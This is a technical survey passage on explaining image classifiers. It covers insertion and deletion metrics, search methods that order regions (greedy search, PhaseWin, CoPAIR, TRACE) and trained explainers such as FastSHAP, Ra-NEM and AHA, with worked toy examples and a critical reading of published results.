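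Even the correlation of 0.95 between insertion and infidelity may be partly accidental. Infidelity depends on the size of a map's scores. If they are all close to zero, it nearly equals the average squared change in the output, however the map ranks the parts of the image. The six best methods on infidelity all have values between 0.0196 and 0.0201, as one would expect if their maps' scores were tiny.

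Planted features can test validity more directly. One could add a small coloured mark to every training photograph of one class, train a classifier, and confirm that adding the mark to other photographs changes their predicted label. A valid metric should then give a higher score to a map that ranks the mark first than to the same map with the mark moved to the end of the ranking. Hsieh and colleagues list controlled tests with known relevant features as future work.

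The four-patch classifier can be used for a small version of this test, because the sky is known to have no effect. Any valid metric should score the order A, C, B, D better than A, C, D, B, because the second order ranks the sky above part of the cow. Deletion and SRG both do so, with SRG giving 0.20 and 0.05 respectively, but insertion gives the two orders the same score.

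## Searching for the best order of regions, 2024 to 2026

RISE, Shapley values, Sobol indices and HSIC estimate a score for each region and sort the regions by it, which doesn't always produce the best order. On the four-patch classifier, f = 0.1 + 0.6 max(A, B) + 0.2 C, all four methods rank the patches A, B, C, D, which scores 0.70 on insertion, while A, C, B, D scores 0.75. Since 2024, several methods have skipped the estimate and searched directly for an order, usually one that raises the insertion curve as early as possible.

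### Greedy search

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, built the order with a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step and never revises it:

1. Divide the image into regions and start with none selected.
2. Add each remaining region to the selected set in turn, and score the enlarged set.
3. Keep the region that raises the score most. The rise is called its marginal gain.
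4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until enough regions have a rank.

The simplest score is sufficiency, the class probability when only the selected regions are visible. On the four-patch classifier, selecting A or B first raises this score by 0.6, selecting C raises it by 0.2, and selecting D doesn't change it. If the program selects A, B no longer adds anything, so C comes second. B and D then tie at zero, and if the program selects B next, the order is A, C, B, D. This order has the best possible insertion score, but not the best deletion score.

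The search can also score necessity, which is 1 minus the class probability when the selected regions are hidden and the rest are visible. The combined score is

F(S) = f(only S visible) + 1 − f(S hidden)

With this score, the search again starts with A. Adding B next raises the score by 0.6, because hiding both parts of the cow lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3. Adding C instead would raise it by only 0.4, with 0.2 from each term. The order becomes A, B, C, D, which is best for deletion but not for insertion.

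Necessity is also useful when regions matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier returns 1 for "goldfinch" if the beak and the eye are both visible, 0.2 if the branch is visible with at most one of them, and 0 otherwise. A search that scores only sufficiency starts with the branch, because neither the beak nor the eye raises the output on its own. The resulting order has an insertion score of 0.30, while the order beak, eye, branch scores 0.50. Hiding the beak lowers the output from 1 to 0.2, so a search that also scores necessity finds the better order.

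### Access to the model

The 2024 version needs more than the classifier's outputs. Two of its four scores resemble sufficiency and necessity, but they compare internal features of the partly hidden image with a target feature instead of using the class probability. A third score favours regions whose features differ from one another. The fourth measures confidence with a network trained by evidential deep learning, a technique for estimating uncertainty.

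It also needs an attribution map from another method before it starts. The program ranks small patches by that map and groups patches of similar rank into regions. The search can reorder these regions but can't split them, so a bad map limits the result.

On correctly classified images, the search improved modestly on HSIC's insertion scores, by 1.1% and 0.2% on two face datasets and by 6.1% on bird photographs. On misclassified bird photographs, the highest confidence the search reached in the correct class was 81% higher than HSIC's.

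*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which has the same main title as the 2024 paper, introduces LiMA, a successor that doesn't need the earlier map. LiMA divides the image using superpixels or Segment Anything, a network that outlines objects. It still scores each set of regions for consistency, collaboration, confidence and effectiveness, and these scores, as the 2024 paper defines them, can't be computed from class probabilities alone. Across several models and datasets, LiMA improved on earlier methods by an average of 36.3% for insertion and 39.6% for deletion.

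PhaseWin, CoPAIR and TRACE, three methods from 2026, only need the classifier to return the probability of the chosen class. The same is true of the greedy search in their experiments, which uses the two-part score F. These methods compute the superpixels from the image alone.

### Submodularity and the greedy guarantee

Greedy search has a well-known guarantee for scores with diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodular. A score F is submodular if, for any set S, any larger set T that contains S, and any region i outside T,

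F(S with i) − F(S) ≥ F(T with i) − F(T)

In other words, a region never adds more to the larger set than to the smaller one. The four-patch classifier's output satisfies this, because A adds 0.6 when B is hidden and nothing when B is visible. The goldfinch classifier's output doesn't, because the beak adds nothing until the eye is visible.

George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that the first k greedy choices reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score for any k regions if the score is submodular, never falls when a region is added, and is 0 for the empty set. With sufficiency as the score, the bound applies to every point on the insertion curve, and therefore to the area under it, after the output for the fully hidden image is subtracted.

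Chen and colleagues stated in 2024 that their score was submodular, assuming that each added region contributes to the explanation. This assumption excludes the difficult cases, such as Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph, where uncovering more pixels did harm. The current version of the LiMA paper drops the claim, treats submodularity only as an inspiration, and allows for regions that are redundant, that work only together, or that interfere with one another.

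Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, prove that the guarantee can't apply to the two-part score except in a trivial case. If R is the set of all regions outside S, then

F(S) + F(R) = [f(S) + 1 − f(R)] + [f(R) + 1 − f(S)] = 2

Since the sum is constant, adding a region to S gains as much as adding it to the set of all the other regions outside S. So if returns diminish for small sets, they increase for large ones. The score can therefore be submodular only if each region always adds the same amount, in which case the program only has to sort the regions after the first step.

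The four-patch classifier happens to be such a case. With the two-part score, A and B always add 0.6 each, C adds 0.4 and D adds 0. It would not be such a case if the cow had three visible parts and the classifier needed only one of them to recognize it. The first part would then add 0.6 because it is sufficient, the second would add nothing, and the third would add 0.6 because hiding it removes the last evidence of the cow.

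Real networks also break the rule that adding a region never lowers the score. In tests on 2,000 photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified, greedy search found partial images for which the network gave the correct class an average probability of 0.74. For each whole photograph, that probability must have been below 0.5 because another class scored higher, so uncovering the remaining regions lowered the average. Perhaps these regions contained misleading evidence. The outline of the mask may also have raised the probability for the partial images, since Zhang and McMillan could get a classifier to predict almost any class by masking a black image.

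The evidence for greedy search on neural networks comes from experiments, not from the 63% guarantee. According to Gu and colleagues, greedy search works well on insertion because that score is higher when gains come early, and the search picks the largest gain at each step.

### The cost of greedy search

With n regions, the first step scores n sets, the second n − 1, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Measuring necessity takes a second query for each set, which doubles the total to 4,160. With 100 regions the doubled total is 10,100, so the number of queries grows quickly as the regions get finer.

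The steps must also run one after another, because the results of each step determine which sets to try next. A program can batch the queries within a step, but ranking 64 regions still takes about 64 rounds, while RISE takes only one.

LiMA saves time by filling the order from both ends. While it looks for the most important regions, it also places those with the lowest gains at the end. This made it 1.6 times as fast as ordinary greedy search. The risk is that a region's gain can change later in the search. If the score were sufficiency alone, the goldfinch's beak would look useless in the first step, and LiMA could place it at the end.

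### How PhaseWin avoids repeated scoring

Greedy search rescores every remaining region after each choice, although most of them have little chance of coming next. PhaseWin rescores them all only at the start of a phase:

1. **Screening.** Calculate the gain of every remaining region and accept the best one, called the anchor.
2. **Pruning.** Compare the other gains with the anchor's. Regions above a fixed fraction of it become candidates for this phase, those below a much smaller fraction drop out, and those in between wait for the next phase.
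3. **Window refinement.** Put the candidates with the highest gains in a window, usually of 16. Recalculate the gains of one or more of them, since the selected set has changed, and then accept or postpone each one. Refill the window from the other candidates.
4. **Exit.** End the phase when a recalculated gain is too small compared with the latest reference gain, and screen all the waiting regions again.

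Suppose the method runs on the four-patch classifier with sufficiency as the score and pruning fractions of 50% and 5%. Screening takes four queries and makes A the anchor. B becomes a candidate because it also gained 0.6, C is left for a later phase, and D drops out. A fifth query shows that B now gains nothing, so the phase ends. If B returns to the pool, two more queries put C second and B drops out. The ranking is then complete except for the order of B and D, and it has taken seven queries instead of ten.

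The proof that computation grows only linearly with n assumes that the regions fall into q groups, such as the parts of an animal, and that the first region from a new group always gains more than another region from a group already in the set. Each anchor then comes from a new group, so there are at most q + 1 phases. Each phase scores at most n regions in the screening, plus a number of rechecks that depends on the window. The total is linear in n if the window is fixed and q doesn't grow with n.

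This assumption suits redundant evidence if the score measures sufficiency alone, but the experiments on classifiers use the two-part score. Under that score, adding the third of a cow's three interchangeable parts gains as much as adding the first, which breaks the assumption. The linear bound therefore doesn't cover a simple kind of redundancy that the groups seem designed to describe.

Gu and colleagues also counted queries on Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects from a text description. With 50, 64 and 100 regions, PhaseWin took 537, 707 and 1,193 queries on average, while greedy search took 2,549, 4,133 and 10,100. PhaseWin's query count grew almost linearly with the number of regions, but only because the window and the exit rule stayed the same. In the main results, the 100-region version, which has a larger window and a stricter exit rule, took 2,853 queries, more than five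 times as many as the 50-region version.

How many queries PhaseWin saves also depends on the network. On Florence-2, a model that handles both images and text, PhaseWin used 2,184 queries and greedy search used 2,548. In the paper's example, Florence-2's response rises faster as more regions appear, so the gains from an earlier screening poorly predict which region should come next.

### PhaseWin, greedy search, RISE and HSIC

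The main test on classifiers used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each of three networks. CLIP ViT-L/14 is a transformer trained to match images with captions, CLIP RN101 is a convolutional network trained in the same way, and ResNet-101 is an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The program was set to divide each photograph into 50 superpixels. Each cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score.

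| Method | Queries | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP RN101 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.636, 0.316 | 0.463, 0.123 | 0.608, 0.243 |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 0.676, 0.262 | 0.441, 0.131 | 0.613, 0.223 |
| Greedy search | 1,736 to 1,744 | 0.824, 0.139 | 0.653, 0.065 | 0.793, 0.145 |
| PhaseWin | 872 to 951 | 0.799, 0.163 | 0.598, 0.067 | 0.767, 0.156 |

Greedy search scores 0.15 to 0.21 higher than HSIC on insertion with only 13% more queries, and it uses about a third as many queries as RISE. PhaseWin reaches 95% of greedy search's insertion score with about half the queries. Greedy search over fifty regions should require 2,550 queries, more than it used, so the superpixel algorithm probably produced only about 41 regions per photograph.

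The comparison favours the search methods because they choose among the same superpixels that the test inserts and deletes, and they optimise the quantities it measures. RISE and HSIC score regions of other shapes, and the evaluation then converts their maps to superpixel rankings.

µFidelity, which checks how well a map's scores predict the effect of hiding random sets, gives a less favourable picture. On CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search scores 0.174, PhaseWin 0.172, HSIC 0.160 and RISE 0.151. A plain gradient map scores 0.188, although its insertion score is only 0.440. µFidelity is a noisy measure, so this doesn't make the gradient map better. But the search methods' large lead on insertion and deletion almost disappears on a measure that they didn't optimise.

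The gap between greedy search and PhaseWin varies widely between photographs. Across 27,000 comparisons, including misclassified images, greedy search scored 0.041 higher on insertion on average. It led by more than 0.10 in 13.1% of them, and these cases accounted for 53.7% of its total advantage. Gu and colleagues attribute the large gaps to superpixels that cut the evidence into fragments. They report that the gap is otherwise within 2%, but excluding a method's worst cases always makes it look better.

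To support this explanation, they divided the three photographs with the largest gaps into fewer regions, which brought PhaseWin close to greedy search. Almost any change would probably narrow such extreme gaps, so a random sample of the difficult photographs would have been a better test. Nevertheless, the idea that coarse regions make the first choices easier led to CoPAIR.

### CoPAIR

In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to improve the start of the search. Greedy search can't undo a poor first choice, and early regions affect every later point on the insertion curve.

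CoPAIR combines neighbouring superpixels into larger groups and looks for a good pair of groups. For 64 regions, it works as follows:

1. Form 16 groups from superpixels that lie close together, and query each group alone.
2. Keep the best 14 groups and query all 91 pairs of them.
3. Choose the best pair, or the best single group if it scores at least 0.1 and the pair would add less than 0.05. If the choice still scores below 0.1, add one more group.
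4. Rank the superpixels inside the chosen groups greedily. Keep the shortest beginning of that ranking that reaches 80% of the choice's score, and release the others.
5. Let greedy search or PhaseWin rank the remaining regions.

Steps 1 and 2 take 107 queries. Trying pairs would find the goldfinch's beak and eye together even if neither had any effect alone. But a group can also contain background and redundant regions, so step 4 releases part of it.

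### TRACE

TRACE searches for a good set of exactly k superpixels, with k = 8 in the main ImageNet tests. There are about 4.4 billion such sets of 64 superpixels. TRACE samples 160 of them with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves its random choices towards the best results so far:

1. Give every region i the same weight, exp(θᵢ), with θᵢ = 0.
2. Draw 32 masks of k regions. The program picks the regions for each mask one at a time without repeats, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
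3. Query each mask and keep the seven with the highest class probability.
4. For each region, calculate p, the share of these seven masks that contain it. Mix in a little of the average share, p′ = 0.95p + 0.05k/n, and update θᵢ to 0.3θᵢ + 0.7 log[p′/(1 − p′)].
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been five rounds, and return the best mask from any round.

A user who only wants to see a few decisive regions can stop there. To produce a full ranking, TRACE orders the eight regions, releases some of them as CoPAIR does, and runs another search to rank the rest.

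TRACE runs only five rounds, and luck strongly affects the first. Even if the seven masks were chosen at random, 39% of the regions would appear in none of them. After the update, such a region has only about a tenth of the weight of one that appeared once. TRACE can therefore nearly eliminate a useful region because it happened to be grouped with unhelpful ones.

The paper estimates how often the search succeeds. If 0.5% of all masks score at least 80% of the best possible value, 160 random masks have a 55% chance of including at least one of them. If each round multiplies the odds of drawing one by 1.5, the chance rises to 88%. The calculation is correct, but the paper assumes both the 0.5% and the 1.5 rather than measuring them.

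### Results for CoPAIR and TRACE

The table gives results for correctly classified ImageNet photographs, each divided into 64 superpixels. The query counts for RISE and HSIC come from *PhaseWin*. The other counts include the queries used to search for a starting set but not those used to evaluate the finished order.

| Method | CLIP RN101: insertion, deletion | Queries | ResNet-101: insertion, deletion | Queries |
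|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.450, 0.111 | 5,000 | 0.622, 0.248 | 5,000 |
| HSIC | 0.434, 0.116 | 1,536 | 0.625, 0.227 | 1,536 |
| PhaseWin | 0.569, 0.050 | 1,790 | 0.804, 0.148 | 1,750 |
| CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 0.669, 0.078 | 1,670 | 0.815, 0.163 | 1,490 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.638, 0.075 | 1,760 | 0.821, 0.158 | 1,520 |
| Greedy search | 0.668, 0.046 | 4,080 | 0.841, 0.130 | 4,080 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704, 0.075 | 3,390 | 0.839, 0.145 | 3,650 |
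| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685, 0.072 | 3,580 | 0.848, 0.142 | 3,730 |

On CLIP ViT-L/14, starting greedy search with TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868, also with fewer queries. RISE and HSIC had scored 0.636 and 0.676 on that network in the 50-region test. A good starting set reduces the number of queries because it replaces the first greedy steps, which require the most queries.

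The clearest gain is on CLIP RN101, where PhaseWin with CoPAIR's starting set matches greedy search on insertion using about 40% of the queries. Other insertion gains are small, and every starting set in the table makes deletion worse. On CLIP RN101, TRACE raises greedy search's insertion score by 0.018 but worsens its deletion score by 0.026. The symmetric relevance gain (insertion minus deletion) is slightly lower with TRACE than without it on both networks (0.613 against 0.622, and 0.706 against 0.711).

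A likely reason is that CoPAIR and TRACE choose their starting sets by sufficiency alone, while the greedy search in these tests also scores necessity. On the four-patch classifier, switching to sufficiency alone turns the best deletion order into the best insertion order. Some of the improvement on insertion may therefore come from dropping necessity at the start rather than from a better search.

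Gu and colleagues partly address this by testing random starting sets on 100 photographs with CLIP ViT-L/14. Greedy search alone had an insertion score of 0.839. Greedy search scored 0.825 to 0.827 after a random start, 0.865 after CoPAIR and 0.872 after TRACE, so the choice of starting set matters. But their ablations don't include a greedy search that scores only sufficiency. That search would need about 2,080 queries for 64 regions, roughly half as many as the greedy search they used, and would show how much CoPAIR and TRACE add.

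TRACE can also help multimodal language models correct wrong answers about objects in photographs. Two models corrected 94% and 96% of their wrong answers when given only the regions in a single TRACE mask, which took about 165 queries to find.

The regions that TRACE selects depend strongly on k. On the same 100 photographs, on average only 43% of the four highest-ranked regions in the eight-region mask also appeared in the mask from a search for four regions. Many photographs may contain several equally good sets of regions, or 160 queries may be too few to find the best one. Repeating the search with different random seeds and comparing the masks' scores would help distinguish these explanations, but the main experiments use a single seed.

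## Explainers trained in advance

PhaseWin uses roughly 900 to 1,800 queries to explain one photograph, and none of the results help with the next one, even if both show the same breed of dog. An amortised explainer is a neural network trained to predict attribution maps for one particular classifier. Training it takes many queries, but afterwards each new map takes about one pass through the network.

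### Masking networks

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a network that takes a photograph and a class and draws a mask over the evidence for that class. Existing methods adjusted a separate mask for each photograph by gradient descent, usually in more than 100 steps. The new network learned from 250,000 ImageNet photographs and then produced more than 100 masks a second. The training loss has four terms:

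loss = 10 · roughness + 0.001 · area − log f(marked region only) + 5 · f(everything else)^0.3

The first two terms favour smooth, small masks. The third is low if the classifier still predicts the class from the marked region alone, and the fourth is low if it no longer predicts the class when that region is removed.

On the four-patch classifier, f = 0.1 + 0.6 max(A, B) + 0.2 C, the loss without the roughness term is lowest for a mask that marks A, B and C. This mask correctly leaves out the sky (D), but like other masks of this kind it doesn't rank the evidence, so the cow and the grass get the same value.

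Dabkowski and Gal also found that a mask can create evidence of its own, a problem that matters for later explainers. They show a nearly invisible mask that stops a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. To make this harder, they filled the hidden regions at random during training, half the time with a blurred copy of the image and otherwise with a random colour plus noise.

The other problem was that the network, when always given the correct class, learned to ignore it and mark the most prominent object. They prevented this by giving it a wrong class 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases.

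Despite the paper's title, the classifier is not a black box during training, because the loss needs its gradients.

### Learning Shapley values

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a training loss that needs only outputs. It is the regression from Kernel SHAP, spread over a whole collection of images:

1. Draw a photograph, a class and a random mask, using Kernel SHAP's weights for the masks.
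2. Let the explainer predict a score for every region.
3. Add up the scores of the visible regions, and compare the sum with the actual rise in output over a fully hidden image.
4. Adjust the explainer to reduce the squared difference.

Kernel SHAP solves a separate regression for each image, while FastSHAP trains one explainer on all the images together. A noisy sample from one photograph therefore also improves FastSHAP's maps for similar photographs. If the scores must add up to the total change in output, the best possible explainer returns exact Shapley values.

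By default, FastSHAP trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a masked photograph what the classifier returned for the complete one. The classifier therefore needs to label each complete training photograph only once, and doesn't have to process any masked ones. Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, has 9,469 training photographs. At Amazon's price of $0.001 per image, labelling them would cost about $9.50, compared with $8 for a single RISE map with 8,000 queries.

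The disadvantage is that the map describes the surrogate. Suppose half of the training photographs are cow scenes that score 0.9, the other half are street scenes that score 0.1, and any one patch, even the sky, is enough to tell them apart. A perfect surrogate returns 0.5 when everything is hidden and 0.9 as soon as any patch of a cow scene is visible. The scene's four patches then have equal Shapley values of 0.1, although the classifier ignores the sky. Jethani and colleagues prefer this kind of explanation because it reflects the information each region carries. It would mislead someone who wants to know what the classifier itself responds to.

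The FastSHAP paper tested the maps by including or excluding the top-ranked regions and measuring the accuracy of a separately trained evaluation network. On Imagenette, FastSHAP did better on exclusion, scoring 0.51 against 0.61 for Kernel SHAP with the same surrogate (lower is better). Kernel SHAP did better on inclusion, with 0.82 against 0.79 (higher is better). Both methods estimate the same Shapley values, so the differences come from sampling noise in Kernel SHAP and imperfect learning in FastSHAP. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, Kernel SHAP's lead on inclusion was larger, at 0.86 against 0.78.

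Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, applied the same loss to transformers with 196 patches, for which Kernel SHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge. Their method, ViT Shapley, hides patches by attention masking, and its explainer starts from an existing transformer instead of random weights. They also proved that

average error ≤ √(2H · (L − L*))

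where L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss that exact Shapley values would have, and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/195, or about 5.9. The error therefore goes to zero as the loss approaches L*. However, the bound can't certify a finished explainer, because nobody knows L*. It isn't zero, since even exact Shapley values can't reproduce every output of a classifier with redundant regions.

### From top-k selection to Ra-NEM

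A neural explanation mask (NEM) is a small network attached to a frozen classifier. It turns the classifier's internal features into a map of important pixels. Earlier versions, such as Dabkowski and Gal's network, marked these pixels without ranking them. Møller and colleagues added a ranking in Ra-NEM, using a simple property of the insertion curve.

Apart from its starting point, the area under that curve is the average output when the k highest-ranked pixels are visible, for k from 1 to the number of pixels. This equals the expected output for a k picked uniformly at random. Training can therefore draw a random k, show the classifier only the top k pixels, and reward a high class probability, without computing whole curves.

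For the order A, B, C, D, the four outputs are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.80. For A, C, B, D, the average is 0.85, so the second order has the lower loss.

Selecting the top k pixels is a yes-or-no decision, which gives the explainer no gradient to learn from. Ra-NEM's training step gets around this as follows:

1. The explainer gives each pixel i a score aᵢ.
2. Add random Gumbel noise, −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1.
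3. Keep the k pixels with the highest noisy scores. This is equivalent to drawing k pixels one at a time without repeats, with probabilities proportional to exp(aᵢ).
4. Fill the other pixels with black, blur or noise, chosen at random, and query the classifier.
5. Use minus the class probability as the loss. For the gradient only, replace the yes-or-no mask with a smooth curve centred on the kth score.

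If the best set of k + 1 pixels always contains the best set of k, one ranking gives the best set of every size. Møller and colleagues concede that this condition is unrealistic for many models. The goldfinch classifier does not meet it, because the best single region is the branch and the best pair is the beak and the eye. The order beak, eye, branch still scores better under the loss, with an average output of 0.67 against 0.47 for starting with the branch.

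### Checking Ra-NEM's results

The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: ResNet50, ConvNeXt, VGG16 and ViT. Ra-NEM trained on 10,000 other photographs from the same validation set. The table gives averages over the classifiers. "Faithfulness" is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

| Method | Faithfulness | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.004 |
| NEMt (an earlier NEM) | 0.423 | 0.005 |
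| RISE | 0.422 | 12.835 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 0.092 |

The times must be seconds per photograph, although the paper describes them as the average for generating attributions "for the full evaluation dataset", which could mean all 1,000 photographs. If they covered all 1,000, Ra-NEM would process 250,000 photographs a second on one graphics card, and RISE would need only 13 milliseconds for a map that took over eight seconds in the HSIC comparison. Once trained, Ra-NEM is about 3,000 times as fast as RISE.

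The paper contains an error in its comparison of Ra-NEM with gradient methods improved by FORgrad, a filter that removes high-frequency noise. The comparison is labelled ResNet50, but the unfiltered scores for Grad-SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Saliency (0.343, 0.374 and 0.294) are averages over all four classifiers. Their ResNet50 scores elsewhere in the paper are 0.389, 0.397 and 0.396.

The filtered scores are probably averages too, because otherwise FORgrad would have made two of the three methods worse on ResNet50. Only Ra-NEM's 0.607 is really a ResNet50 score. If we use Ra-NEM's average of 0.494 instead, its lead over the best filtered method (0.407) shrinks from 0.200 to 0.087.

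The 0.607 may also be slightly high by chance. Møller and colleagues retrained Ra-NEM for ResNet50 five times with the same settings, and all five runs scored lower, between 0.581 and 0.602. RISE scored 0.568 on that network, so Ra-NEM stayed ahead every time, though by less than in the main result.

### Differentiable deletion and insertion

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an explainer called AHA (amortized hybrid attribution) on both scores. Both depend only on the order of the regions, so they replace the strict order with a soft one that has a gradient:

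1. Average the explainer's map over a grid. The grid's size varies at random from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28 and its position also shifts, so that the explainer can't adapt to particular borders.
2. Compare each region's score with evenly spaced target values, one for each rank. The closer the match, the better the region suits that rank.
3. Add Gumbel noise, then rescale the rows and columns of this table in turn until each adds up to 1. Every entry is now the share of a region that belongs to a rank.
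4. Add up the first k ranks to get a soft mask of the top k regions.
5. Compute soft deletion and insertion scores from 16 such masks, and train the explainer to lower the first and raise the second.

Suppose two regions have scores of 0.9 and 0.4. Without noise and at the default smoothness, the first soft mask contains 56% of the higher-scoring region and 44% of the other, so it hardly separates them. With a gap of 10, the shares are 99% and 1%. Clear masks produce steeper curves, so the explainer learns to spread its scores further apart.

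AHA and Ra-NEM optimise different things, because Ra-NEM's loss never involves removing the top-ranked pixels and so rewards only insertion. On the four-patch classifier, AHA's loss is lowest for the ranking A, B, C, D, while Ra-NEM's is lowest for A, C, B, D. Møller and colleagues treat the insertion and deletion scores as equivalent because their deletion formula is reversed.

The main test ran the transformer ViT-B/16 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and averaged each score over black, gray and blurred fills. TIS and ViT-CX score transformer patches by removing them in groups, while MDA searches for the best order of patches separately for each photograph.

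| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Difference | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 | 0.251 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.396 | 0.860 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.645 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| AHA, one pass | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| AHA, refined | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.547 |

With one pass, AHA matches or beats MDA and is about 850 times as fast, but it does worse than TIS on the difference. The refined version beats TIS by training the explainer for three more steps on each photograph before explaining it. This makes it partly a search method, and it needs the classifier's gradients for every map.

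### Access to the classifier

Of these explainers, only FastSHAP meets the strict definition of a black-box method.

| Method | Needed for training | Needed for each map |
|---|---|---|
| Dabkowski and Gal's network | gradients | image and class |
| FastSHAP | outputs | image |
| ViT Shapley | outputs, and weights to fine-tune a surrogate | image |
| Ra-NEM | gradients | internal features |
| AHA, one pass | gradients | image and class |
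| AHA, refined | gradients | gradients |

A company could train the first network or AHA on its own classifier and give the explainer to customers who have only API access. This doesn't help if the classifier's owner won't cooperate. Training also requires suitable photographs, and Schinagl and colleagues note that these may be unavailable for proprietary models.

### When training pays for itself

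If training takes time T, a map from the trained explainer takes time e, and a map from a slower method takes time c, training pays for itself after

N = T / (c − e)

images. The published times give these break-even points:

| Explainer | Slower method | Training | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP, Imagenette | Kernel SHAP | 146 minutes | 135 |
| FastSHAP, CIFAR-10 | Kernel SHAP | 694 minutes | 1,529 |
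| FastSHAP, Imagenette | Grad-CAM | 146 minutes | about 560,000 |
| Ra-NEM | RISE | 12 to 16 minutes | 60 to 81 |
| Ra-NEM | Integrated Gradients | 12 to 16 minutes | 7,700 to 16,300 |
| AHA, one pass | MDA | 4.5 hours | 1,190 |
| AHA, one pass | TIS | 4.5 hours | 14,070 |

The ranges for Ra-NEM cover the four classifiers. Training AHA used four graphics cards at once, so its break-even points in computing time are about four times as high, roughly 4,800 and 56,000 images.

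Counting queries gives a similar result for Ra-NEM. Training made ten passes over 10,000 photographs with six values of k for each, a total of 600,000 masked queries. The same number of queries would produce 75 RISE maps with 8,000 masks each, or about 785 HSIC maps. The equivalent number of maps would be higher if the backward passes in training were also counted. HSIC is therefore a harder baseline to beat than RISE, but neither Ra-NEM nor AHA was compared with it.

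Shorter training also produces worse maps. With one value of k per photograph instead of six, Ra-NEM trained for ResNet50 in 252 seconds instead of 700, but its score fell to 0.520, below RISE's.

The time needed to train an explainer hardly matters to a hospital with a million scans and a fixed classifier. RISE is faster overall for someone investigating twenty suspicious predictions, because it needs no training. A team that updates its classifier every week has to retrain the explainer each time.

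### Optimising the score used for the comparison

A method that maximises a score should do well on that score. Good deletion and insertion scores for AHA show that its training worked and generalises to new photographs. They are much weaker evidence that its maps are faithful, because any flaw in the scores is also a flaw in the training. Good scores are also weaker evidence of faithfulness for greedy search, PhaseWin and MDA, because these methods search for a high score on each photograph.

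Møller and colleagues partly accept this. Their title addresses "those who believe in faithfulness", and they argue that if the curves measure something desirable, the principled approach is to optimise them directly. Their argument holds for someone who wants the ranking with the highest insertion curve, but it doesn't answer the objection that masks can raise the curve by creating evidence, as Zhang and McMillan showed with optimised masks on a black image.

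MDA beats TIS on its developers' test but loses to it in the larger one, which suggests how much the choice of test can matter. The developers' test uses 5,000 photographs that the classifier recognises confidently, with black as the fill for deletion and a blur adapted to each photograph for insertion. Schinagl and colleagues also scored these photographs with the ROAD fill, which blends each gap into its surroundings. The table gives the difference between the two removal curves, where higher is better.

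| Method | Black and blur | ROAD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 | −0.023 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 | −0.022 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 | −0.126 |
| AHA, one pass | 0.716 | 0.555 | −0.161 |

The two methods that optimise the scores lose 0.13 and 0.16, while the other two lose about 0.02. AHA still comes first, but its lead over TIS falls from 0.151 to 0.012. ROAD penalises scattered masks less, which may explain some of AHA's loss because its maps are finer. This can't explain MDA's loss, because MDA ranks whole patches, as TIS does. Much of the optimised methods' advantage most likely depends on the particular fills.

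### Other fills and the minimal deletion set

Møller and colleagues answer the objection with several further tests. In one, on ConvNeXt, they scored the maps using noise, black and blur fills in turn. Ra-NEM came first each time, with 0.429, 0.466 and 0.261, against 0.266, 0.267 and 0.198 for RISE. But Ra-NEM was trained with these three fills, so the test doesn't show how it performs with an unfamiliar one.

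An experiment in the appendix is better evidence. Ra-NEM was trained with only one fill and scored in the usual way, with black for deletion and blur for insertion. The version trained only on noise scored 0.465, although it was trained on neither black nor blur. The version trained on all three fills scored 0.468, and RISE scored 0.253 on the same network. So Ra-NEM's large lead on ConvNeXt doesn't come from training with the fills used for scoring, although three fills on one network are a small sample.

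The minimal deletion set is the share of the image that must be removed, starting with the top-ranked pixels, to change the classifier's prediction. Lower is better. On ResNet50, the share was 16.8% for Ra-NEM and 24.2% for RISE. On ConvNeXt, it was 21.2% for Ra-NEM and 43.8% for RISE.

This test uses one point on a deletion curve with a black fill, so it shares that curve's weaknesses. It is still informative about Ra-NEM because its loss covers only insertion, which doesn't guarantee good results on deletion. Suppose the four-patch classifier stops predicting "cow" when its output falls below 0.5. Removing patches in the order A, B, C, D then changes the prediction after two patches, but the order A, C, B, D, which is better under Ra-NEM's loss, takes three. Ra-NEM's success on real networks suggests that its training found pixels that also matter for deletion.

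### Does the explainer describe the classifier or the object?

An explainer could get good scores by learning where objects usually are, because most classifiers rely on the object to some extent. Dabkowski and Gal's network did something like this before they added the wrong labels to its training.

To test whether Ra-NEM had learned a shortcut such as outlining the object, Møller and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. The average rank correlation was 0.051, so the maps changed almost completely. The researchers conclude that Ra-NEM depends on how the classifier works and hasn't learned such a shortcut.

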